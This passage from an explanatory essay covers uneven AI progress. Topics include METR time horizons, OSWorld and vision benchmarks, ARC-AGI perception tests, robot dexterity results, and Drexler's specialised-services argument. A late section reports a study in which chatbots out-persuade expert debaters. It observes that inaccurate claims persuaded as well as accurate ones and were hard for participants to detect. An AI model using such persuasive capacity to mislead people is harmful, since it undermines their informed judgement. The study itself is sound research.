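| Adversarial settings | Uses that invite attack | No lag, except on deliberately misleading pictures |

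Toner offered her reasons to explain jaggedness in general, and the last column shows that they would explain weak vision poorly. They fit long office tasks better. Training data is the only explanation in the table that clearly predicts trouble with counting, and it also predicts that the trouble can be fixed.

### METR's comparison across domains

The broadest measurement of uneven progress is *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do by themselves. METR's usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a system completes 50% of the time. It first calculated horizons by running models on software and research tasks. For this comparison it used nine benchmarks whose tasks it could match with some estimate of how long a person takes, and mostly reused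 public scores.

The method assumes that a system's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. In symbols,

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *S*(*β* × log₂(*h*/*t*)),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls with length. As in the four-axis model, *c* allows for guessing and *S* is the S-shaped curve. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the system succeeds half the time, apart from lucky guesses. METR's software tasks gave a *β* of about 0.6. At that value, a system with a one-hour horizon would complete about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

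If a benchmark published results for easy and hard tasks separately, METR could estimate both *h* and *β*. If it published only an overall score, METR assumed that *β* was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. METR did this for OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer. According to Epoch AI, people needed a median of about 112 seconds for its tasks. The best system in spring 2025 completed 42.5% of them. Treating every task as a 112-second task gives a horizon of about 80 seconds. METR also lengthened the task times because people failed about a quarter of attempts, which raises the rough figure to just under two minutes.

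| Domain | Time horizon, 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | About 50 to 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate, about two years behind |
| Tesla's driver-assistance software | Estimated from distance between human interventions | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not estimated |

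The ratio and the delay describe the same lag. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, which take just under two years at four months each.

Poor vision alone can't explain the lag in the computer-use row. OSWorld's developers did find that more than 75% of 550 failed attempts included inaccurate mouse clicks, often after a sound plan. But systems lagged by about as much on WebArena, METR's other computer-use benchmark, which gives agents a web page's underlying structure as text. The video results are also evidence against a general weakness in seeing. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR gave no horizon for video because length hardly affected difficulty.

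METR warned that any single benchmark's result was noisy, and for OSWorld the assumed value of *β* adds further error. The comparison is also more than a year old, and AI computer use has changed a lot since then.

### Computer use in 2026

On short tasks, seeing no longer lags behind reasoning. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for the benchmark's revised version, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, in a category for models that get no text description of the screen. The best system of any kind reached 90.2%. People scored about 72% on the original tasks, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, current models can evidently see a screen well enough to click in the right place.

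*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) had already introduced a much harder test in June. It has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts while new emails arrive, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. Full completion is the share of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoint credit it earns. In XLANG Lab's own runs, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%.

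Scores have risen since. The company Steel keeps a public list, which in late November 2026 included these results.

| System | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Sai | Simular, its developer | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, its developer | 32.0% | 66.9% |
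| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, its developer | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, its developer | Not listed | 72.6% |

The last two rows don't compare directly with the rest. Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading for its run, and OpenAI used a subset of tasks that work offline. Snorkel AI and Simular helped create the benchmark, so none of these runs is fully independent. The two scores rank systems differently, since Sai earned more partial credit than Claude Opus 5 but finished fewer tasks. Claude Opus 5 earned about 54% of the credit on average on the tasks it didn't finish, but a partly finished expense claim may be useless.

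METR's formula allows a rough comparison with 2025. If *β* is again 0.6, finishing 31.4% of tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours implies a horizon of about 40 minutes. That is around 20 times the horizon in spring 2025, roughly a year and a half earlier, which was just under two minutes. A horizon that doubles every four months grows by about the same factor in that time, so computer use seems to have kept pace with METR's software trend without catching up. The estimate is loose, however, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 finished only 20 to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes, fewer than the formula predicts.

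Other problems hold agents back more than poor vision does on these longer tasks. XLANG Lab found that agents carried out individual steps well but lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks. They did worst when a task depended on unstated facts that they had to recover and keep up to date. GPT-5.5's partial score on tasks needing visual and spatial precision was 51.2%, slightly above its overall 49.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9% on those tasks, several points below its overall result, which is consistent with Claude models' weaker results on visual tests in Epoch AI's factor analysis. GPT-5.5 also avoided much of the visual work by putting 78% of its effort into code, files and other programmatic methods.

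These failures fit Toner's point about context quite well. The facts are spread over emails, bank records and old forms on the computer, and nobody has gathered them into the instructions. Ease of checking explains less, because each task comes with automatic checks that developers could in principle use for training.

### Tests of basic vision

Exam questions with pictures are an unreliable measure of sight, because a model that knows the subject can often work out the answer from the wording. Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, but *BabyVision* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models reached 42.9% on the same benchmark with the images removed. Tests of basic vision therefore use questions that need no special knowledge. On one of these, BLINK, people score 95.7%, and the leading models of 2024 scored far lower.

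Two such tests compare models with children. BabyVision covers abilities that people develop before language, and its comparison group is aged 3 to 12. *KidVis* (2026) gave ten kinds of simple visual task to 20 models and a group of six- and seven-year-olds, and the models did substantially worse. Both tests date from January 2026, so they don't cover models released in the second half of that year.

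A test from November, *HumanSightBench*, covers those models. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about pictures for it. They kept a question only if three people independently got it right and nobody could answer it from the text alone. They then removed questions that models already answered easily. A model passed a question if any of its three attempts was correct.

| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
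|---|---|---|
| Recognising shapes | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| Tracing lines | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognising mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Reading charts | 55.8% | 78.7% |
| Recognising contours | 24.6% | 68.9% |
| Recognising characters | 19.6% | 53.9% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% |

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the eight models, just ahead of Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at 63.9%. People would score close to 100% because of how Su and colleagues chose the questions, so the gap has not closed on this test. But scores for following a line through crossings, a skill close to the one in Toner's example, rose from 28% to 84% between two OpenAI models.

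The 65.6% is not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra reads an ordinary picture correctly, because removing easy questions lowers models' scores relative to a random sample of pictures, while allowing three attempts raises them. The screening may also exaggerate recent progress. If Su and colleagues screened with models like GPT-5.6 Sol, the remaining questions are disproportionately ones that such models got wrong, and a newer model with different weaknesses would score higher even if its sight were no better overall. Conditions also differed slightly for people, who could zoom in on the original images.

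The order of the scores is a problem for the evolutionary explanation. GPT-6 Astra is better at reading charts, which are a few centuries old, than at recognising contours, which animals did long before humans existed. But its worst ability is exact counting. Many animals can estimate how many things they see, but counting to 106, the correct answer to one question about coloured rings, requires number words. GPT-6 Astra's three guesses for that question were 56, 78 and 121.

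Some of the wrong answers look more like the effect of training data. One picture shows a jagged speech bubble, the kind comics use for shouting, containing the letters "cirto". Four leading models all answered "Grito", the Spanish for "shout", on every attempt. They had apparently given the word that usually appears in such a bubble instead of reading the letters. Su and colleagues say that examples like this don't establish a cause, and that only a training experiment would show whether more data fixes the problem. If it does, weak counting is a gap in training that could disappear within a release or two. Otherwise, the cause is probably something about how these models take in images.

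### The same problem as a picture and as text

A model can get a question about a picture wrong because it misreads the picture or because it reasons badly about what the picture contains. Giving it the same problem in words helps separate the two causes. Suppose a model reads a picture correctly with probability *s* and solves a correctly read problem with probability *r*. If a misreading always spoils the answer, the model's score on pictures is *s* × *r*. If it never misreads the text version, its score on text is *r*. So a model that scores 60% on text and 30% on pictures reads about half of the pictures correctly. A model that scores 30% on both reads the pictures correctly, and its errors come from reasoning.

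This has mattered most for the ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. François Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019 as a test of reasoning from few examples, and for years models struggled with them even though people found them easy. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) hypothesises that much of this gap came from perception. People take in a grid at a glance and notice its shapes and symmetries, whereas models often receive it as rows of digits. The paper's experiment has two stages. The first turns each image into a description in ordinary language, and the second reasons about the descriptions.

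The direction of the effect depends on the format. In the first trials of *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025), models did worse on ARC-AGI grids as images than on the same grids as text. Images helped them with the overall layout, but text gave them the exact colour of each square. People would surely do better with the images, since few could spot a symmetry in 30 rows of digits. The text version replaces one kind of perception with another, which a model may be better or worse at, so it is not a neutral measure of *r*.

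Format also matters in ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 version made up of small games without instructions. The model receives each frame as a grid of integers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) compares nine ways of presenting the opening frames of two games and scores how well a model then understood the scene. With a plain list of coordinates, the model scored 3 out of 28, partly because it mistook a gauge of the remaining moves for decoration. With a short briefing on the objects and their relationships, it scored 25 from far less text. The paper concludes that models run out of moves mainly because they misperceive the game, and only secondarily because they plan badly.

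That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Two opening frames are a small sample, and a player can describe a scene correctly and still lose the game. More importantly, a briefing that explains how objects relate gives the player some of the reasoning as well. To show that perception alone is at fault, an experiment would need a description that names every object and its position but leaves the player to work out what each one is for.

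Meanwhile, scores on the games rose quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve all the games and that the best model at the March release scored 0.50%. Its later posts, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, put the best scores at 30.16% in July and 62.7% in September. On the original puzzles, where the average person scores about 64%, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%.

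On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, it also scored 99.9% when the foundation ran the same model with different surrounding software. That software used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's working text over a long game. The 37-point difference is therefore hard to attribute to either seeing or reasoning ability as such. It probably reflects how well the model could keep track of what it had already tried, which is close to the weakness XLANG Lab found in long office tasks. A simple division into seeing and reasoning would have attributed the difference to the wrong ability, because neither *s* nor *r* includes memory.

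### Recognition with little reasoning

Some systems have the opposite profile, with good sight and almost no reasoning. In 2014, Facebook's DeepFace judged whether two photographs showed the same person with 97.35% accuracy, against about 97.5% for people on the same test. The following year, Microsoft's image-labelling network achieved a lower error rate than the estimate for humans. Neither system could plan or draw conclusions from what it recognised. On those tests, seeing reached human level almost a decade before OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. Reasoning therefore doesn't always come first, although it did for checkers in 1988 and for general models in the 2020s.

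These systems were narrow, and recognition is only part of seeing. A network that labels a photograph "eggs" may be unable to count them. High accuracy at recognition can also depend on irrelevant features of the image. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a neural network from 2018 that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. But it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because the malignant lesions in its training images often had one beside them. A dermatologist would see the ruler too, but would know that it was there to measure the lesion and had no bearing on whether the lesion was cancer.

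## Handling objects and influencing people

The two kinds of manipulation, handling objects and influencing people, depend on different technology and have developed at very different speeds. A system that can see a towel and knows how to fold it may still be unable to do so, and robots in 2026 fail at many household jobs that almost any adult can do. Ordinary chatbots, however, are now better than champion debaters at changing strangers' minds in text conversations.

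### From camera image to motor command

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. RT-2 was an early example. A more recent one is π0.7, which the American company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 joins an open Google language model with four billion parameters to an "action expert", a network of 860 million parameters that generates the motions.

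Suppose the instruction is "put the mug in the sink". A typical VLA cuts each camera image into small patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction and the robot's current joint angles. The language model then processes all the lists together, which links the word "mug" to the patches that show the mug. As with RT-2, the earlier training on web pictures helps with a mug unlike any in the robot's own data. The action expert uses the result to produce a short sequence of target positions for the joints. The motors move the joints to those positions, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

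RT-2 produced its target positions as if they were text. Its developers divided the range of each movement into 256 levels, and the model predicted one level after another, much as a chatbot predicts words. π0, the 2024 ancestor of π0.7, used a method called flow matching, which produces the whole sequence at once. For a robot with two arms and seven values per arm, 50 time steps come to 700 numbers. The model starts from 700 random numbers, *A₀*, and improves them in ten rounds:

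*Aₖ₊₁* = *Aₖ* + 0.1 × *v*(*Aₖ*, *o*),

where *o* stands for the images, the instruction and the joint angles, and *v* is the network's estimate of the direction in which the numbers should change. To train the network, developers take a recorded movement, blend it with random noise and teach the network to point from the noise towards the recording. After ten rounds the random numbers have become about a second of motion. The random start helps when a task has several good solutions. If half the recordings pass a bottle on the left and half pass it on the right, a network that learned the average would knock the bottle over. With flow matching, some random starts lead left and others lead right.

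Large networks take longer to compute an answer than small ones, and a robot can't always wait. Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, therefore used one of each in its first Helix model in 2025. The large network interpreted the scene about eight times a second, and the small one adjusted the joints 200 times a second. A mug that slips from a robot's fingers falls nearly 8 centimetres in an eighth of a second, but only about a tenth of a millimetre in a two-hundredth of a second. The large network can be slower because the cupboard where the mugs belong stays the same from one second to the next.

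Google also separates planning from control. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a reasoning model that directs a separate vision-language-action (VLA) model and halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby. The planner should only assign tasks the controller can carry out, so Google also tests whether the planner can judge if a task is physically feasible and ask a person for clarification.

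A planner and a controller can fail independently, as a test in Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) illustrates. The company told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which it had collected no demonstrations. After a few false starts, the robot completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, so it could already make most of the movements and mainly lacked the plan. The company then trained the planner on those instructions, and the robot's unaided performance improved significantly without any new recordings of arm movements. Air fryers weren't entirely new to the model, since its developers later found two training episodes in which a robot closed one.

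### What robots could do in 2026

In September, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that had contributed no training data. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, gives 237 successes in 420 trials under blind evaluation. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* adds that a trial counted only if the robot finished the whole task, and that the robots had already trained for these tasks elsewhere. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the figures come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed.

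The start-up Sunday Robotics reported a much higher success rate for a single chore. Its wheeled robot Memo folded laundry in unfamiliar homes with 99.1% success, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). The garments ranged from baby clothes to 8XL shirts.

Google DeepMind's July results for Gemini Robotics 2 depend heavily on the movement required. *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post by the software company eesel AI, relays success rates of 89.6% for precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper, and 40% for sealing a ziplock bag and 36% for screwing in a light bulb with a five-fingered hand. The post concludes that more complicated hands gave worse results on fine work, but the tasks also differed, so the hand may not be the cause. Another company blog post, Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives 76.3% for a humanoid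 picking objects off a shelf and 45.7% for picking them off the floor.

Independent tests have produced much lower numbers. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that academic institutions run without company involvement, tested ten robot controllers on 18 real-world tasks with two-armed robots. Each controller had ten attempts per task, and three evaluators scored the recordings double-blind. The best controller, Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its trials. Human experts operating the same arms by remote control succeeded every time.

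The table lists these results alongside those from two other benchmarks. *LocoManiLab* (2026) tests controllers for humanoids that must move around and handle objects, and *WorldLeague* (2026) consists of simulated robot tasks. A dash marks a percentage given without a trial count. Sunday's minimum of 106 is the smallest number of attempts that could give 99.1% after rounding.

| System | Task | Trials | Success | Who measured it |
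|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-2, on Memo | Folding laundry in unfamiliar homes | At least 106 | 99.1% | Sunday Robotics, its developer |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Precise insertion with a gripper | — | 89.6% | Google DeepMind, its developer |
| Helix 2.5 | Three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | 420 | 56% | Figure, its developer |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Screwing in a light bulb with a five-fingered hand | — | 36% | Google DeepMind, its developer |
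| XR-1 | Humanoid tasks absent from training | 10 per task | 25.2% | *LocoManiLab* |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Simulated tasks with varied physical demands | 60 tasks | 13 tasks | *WorldLeague* |
| π0.5 | 18 real tasks with two-armed robots | 180 | 12.8% | *RoboDojo* |

Part of the gap between company and independent results comes from the choice of task. On one of the *RoboDojo* robots, π0.5 stacked bowls in six of ten attempts but never inserted a charger. If a company filmed only the bowls, its robot would look fairly capable. Physical Intelligence itself has written that impressive demonstrations are typically designed for one environment, often with training data from the test scene or somewhere very similar. Tony Zhao, Sunday's chief executive, complains that each demonstration uses a different robot, setting and object, which makes it hard to tell whether the field is progressing. He wants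 companies to state exactly what a robot can do, where they tested it, and how much extra training or human help it needed.

Independent tests are biased in the other direction, because their builders look for tasks that are hard for current robots. They also tend to miss the newest systems. *RoboDojo* froze its published results in early July, before Gemini Robotics 2 and Helix 2.5 came out, and trained each controller only once per type of robot. But it gave the controllers 100 demonstrations of every real task, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the 12.8% score.

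Unfamiliarity does cause a steep drop in performance where researchers have measured its effect. XR-1 scored 25.2% on new tasks and 80.2% on the tasks in its training. When *LocoManiLab* changed the surroundings as well, the best of its twelve controllers averaged 15.5%. Most controllers in *RoboDojo*'s simulated tests lost more than half their points when the lighting, background, clutter and objects changed. The top scorer under standard conditions fell from 21.98 points out of 100 to 1.57. Sunday's result is the exception, but it covers one chore that the company had worked on until it was reliable. Vacuuming and making coffee did not yet meet Sunday's own standard for readiness.

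### Too little data, or no sense of touch

Roboticists disagree about what limits robots' dexterity. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg argues that the main shortage is data. Goldberg is a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots also need records of motor commands matched to video, and the largest such dataset he knew of held about one year's worth. At that rate of collection, he calculates, it would take 100,000 years to give a robot as much training data as a chatbot has.

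Goldberg doesn't expect the rate to stay that low, and it hasn't. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data in less than a year, or about 11 years of continuous recording. If the yearly amount doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years after about 13 years. Robots may also need far less than that, since a VLA starts with a language model's knowledge of the world and only has to learn how to move. π0.7 could fold laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms even though nobody had recorded those arms folding laundry. Physical Intelligence says the model succeeded as often as expert human operators trying the task on those arms for the first time.

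Simulation and online video are cheaper than robot recordings, but Goldberg doubts that they are good enough. Simulation works well for drones and walking robots, but handling objects depends on friction, slight bending and shifting contact between surfaces, which are very difficult to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but software can't yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Goldberg proposes combining learning with conventional engineering, putting robots to work on limited jobs, and collecting data from them as they go, an approach in which he has a commercial interest. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years this way.

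Figure is investing in human video instead. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that the company decided to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. In its September test, the success rate was 56% with pretraining on the human data and 9% without it, with the same task-specific training in both cases. If independent testers can reproduce this result, it will be strong evidence that robots can learn a lot from watching people, despite the imprecision that worries Goldberg.

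Rodney Brooks, the critic of "sense, plan, act", argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that human dexterity depends on touch, which video leaves out. He cites film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

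Brooks also argues from the history of AI. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all succeeded by learning from large datasets, but engineers already knew how to record each signal and put it into a suitable form. Telephone companies, for example, had spent decades working out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch, so Brooks thinks companies that collect more video are collecting the wrong data.

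Figure's results don't refute this, because both sides would expect success with towels and beds. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says a robot can handle towels and T-shirts without touch because it can see whether it has hold of the cloth, and an error of one to three centimetres doesn't matter. The light bulb and the ziplock bag are better tests, and Gemini Robotics 2 did badly on both. *X2Real* (2026) likewise found near-zero success at plugging in a charger and turning a screw, though its four controllers often got partway. But these failures could also come from a lack of examples, so they don't show that a lack of touch is the cause.

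The human operators in *RoboDojo* are a problem for Brooks's argument. Using the same grippers, they succeeded every time at plugging in chargers and putting tubes into narrow holes. The training recordings contain camera images and the robot's state, but no fingertip readings. A good enough controller could therefore do these tasks without touch sensors in the robot's fingertips. Brooks could reply that the operators have a lifetime of touch to help them interpret what they see, and that a benchmark built from remote-controlled demonstrations will leave out any task that can't be done by remote control. The woman in the film did eventually light her match, though, so losing touch in her fingertips made her slow and clumsy but not incapable.

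Some failures seem to have more to do with checking whether a step has worked than with data or touch. In *RoboDojo*'s simulated key task, many controllers failed to line up the key but went through the motion of inserting it anyway. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), no controller exceeded 30% on any task, and controllers with quite different designs failed in highly correlated ways. That points to something they share, such as similar training data, rather than to a flaw in one design. Larger general models might notice a misaligned key. *WorldLeague* slightly supports this, since the best of its 13 systems was Claude Fable 5.2, a general model. But Claude failed 47 of the 60 tasks, and Goldberg specifically distrusts simulated contact.

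The dispute leads to very different forecasts. Scientific American quotes Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, calling capable humanoids "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025. Brooks expects even the first profitable deployment of humanoids with minimal dexterity to take more than ten years. Nvidia sells hardware to robot makers, while Brooks's company builds wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors. One early deployment, a ten-month pilot at a BMW factory in 2025, doesn't clearly support either forecast. Figure's robots did real work there, moving more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding, but BMW added safety barriers for it, and the pilot doesn't show that such a deployment would be profitable.

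### Narrow physical skills at expert level

Machines already beat people at some narrow physical tasks. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their drone Swift had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, using only its own camera and onboard computer. They had trained it mostly in simulation, which fits Goldberg's claim that flight is much easier to simulate than contact.

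Unlike racing, table tennis involves something like handling objects, because the robot has to hit a moving ball at the right angle. In 2024, Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player. It played at the level of a solid amateur at a time when few other robot arms could compete with people at any sport.

The Rubik's Cube is the clearest example of pure speed at handling an object. In 2025, a machine built by students at Purdue University solved one in 0.103 seconds, when the fastest people needed about three seconds. The machine's motors are attached to the cube's six faces, so it doesn't have to grasp and re-grip the cube as a human hand does. Industrial robots also get much of their speed and reliability from engineers removing the difficult part of the task. Expert-level results in such settings are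 therefore of little use in predicting when a robot will be able to clear an unfamiliar kitchen table.

### Persuading strangers by text

AI has reached expert level at influencing people in at least one setting, short text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with several kinds of human persuader across four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. Most of the team work at Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, which funded the research.

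In the first three experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI or a person, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes and rated the position again. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, moved people's ratings by about 13 points relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

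| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the ten positions, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent eight more hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Comparing each study separately, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

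An unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the AI was limited to roughly human length and speed, its lead disappeared and it tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, so the AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information. A 2025 experiment in *Science* with nearly 77,000 British participants had already found that giving many facts was the most persuasive strategy for chatbots, and that methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

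The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift. One conversation therefore has at most a small lasting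 effect, and nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

None of this demonstrates social manipulation, because the researchers told the models to persuade by providing information and didn't ask them to deceive anyone. The results suggest that dishonesty would be hard for the audience to spot. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how much the partner had got wrong. But sustained deception requires much more than a false statistic about tax policy, because the system has to keep its story consistent and hide its purpose from someone who may check.

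The study also doesn't show that AI can control what people do. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs almost nothing, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger. An employee deciding whether to hand over a password has more to lose and can ask a colleague first. The study doesn't cover speech, meetings in person or persuasion by someone the listener already trusts, where people may do better than AI.

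### Why influence came first

If the standard is paid work, physical manipulation came first, because a factory was using the Unimate robot decades before anyone paid for a chatbot to persuade people. If the standard is expert performance, text persuasion came first, because by 2026 AI could persuade unfamiliar people at that level but could not yet handle unfamiliar objects as well as an expert.

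Part of that gap comes from how good people are at each task. Expert operators completed every one of *RoboDojo*'s real tasks, so a robot has to be almost perfect to match them. Expert persuaders mostly fail, and among participants who began by opposing a position, between 24% and 34% supported it after talking to a person, compared with 48% after talking to an AI. An AI can therefore fail with about half of these participants and still be the best persuader in the study, while a robot that fails at half its tasks is much worse than the expert operators. Persuasion is also useful at low success rates, because a failed attempt usually does little harm and the system can move on to the next person.

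The rest of the gap reflects a real difference in how developers acquire the two abilities. Hackenburg and colleagues used ordinary commercial models with written instructions. The models' command of language and general knowledge was enough, without a separate persuasion component. Physical manipulation needed an action expert, recordings of movement and a robot. Developers can easily leave out a robot arm, but they can't easily separate a model's ability to explain things well from its ability to influence people, because explaining a policy and arguing for it take much the same skill. They can train a model to refuse some persuasive requests, which limits how people use the ability without removing it. For now, a general model that can barely plug in a charger through a robot can already persuade people to give small sums of money, and its easiest way to move an object may be to ask a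 person to do it.

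## Whether narrow systems come before general ones

Many of AI's first expert-level results came from narrow systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo and the racing drone Swift, neither of which could do the other's task. Some researchers expect this pattern to continue, with a growing collection of specialised systems doing most of the work people now do before any single system can do all of it. If they are right, most AI in use will have only a few of a person's abilities.

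The argument has four premises:

- Developers can train one ability without training the rest.
- A system with only that ability is worth deploying.
- Many such systems together can do most valuable work.
- General systems don't displace them.

Models of proteins and weather are good evidence that developers can train and sell abilities separately. The claim about displacement is weaker, because general models have taken over a lot of language work that once needed specialised software.

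### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case for specialised systems. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued against picturing advanced AI as one agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. He proposed an alternative called comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document. In his account, companies keep adding services, including some that develop new ones, until the collection can do whatever a general agent could. Nobody then has a strong practical reason to build the agent.

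Drexler bases much of his case on the division of labour. An organic chemist and a financial manager can train at the same time because neither needs much of what the other learns, and he expects the same to hold for machines. He also points out that engineers build broad systems by joining narrower parts. A self-driving car that takes spoken requests has separate components for vision, planning and speech, and its makers can test each one alone and reuse it elsewhere.

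Something has to send each task to the right service. Drexler suggests describing both tasks and services as vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that similar things have similar lists. The match between a task *t* and a service *s* is then their cosine similarity,

(*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the first number says how much a task involves images and the second how much it involves medicine. A request to check an X-ray might be (0.8, 0.6). It scores 0.80 against a photo labeller at (1, 0), 0.60 against a drug-interaction checker at (0, 1) and 0.96 against a scan reader at (0.6, 0.8), so the scan reader gets the job. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers. If no service is close enough, the request goes to a slower system that trains a new one.

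Some of Drexler's services perform a narrow task but need broad knowledge to do it well. Translation, his main example, improves with knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology. Specialisation therefore saves less effort, since a system that has to learn about nearly everything to do one job has already learned much of what it would need for others.

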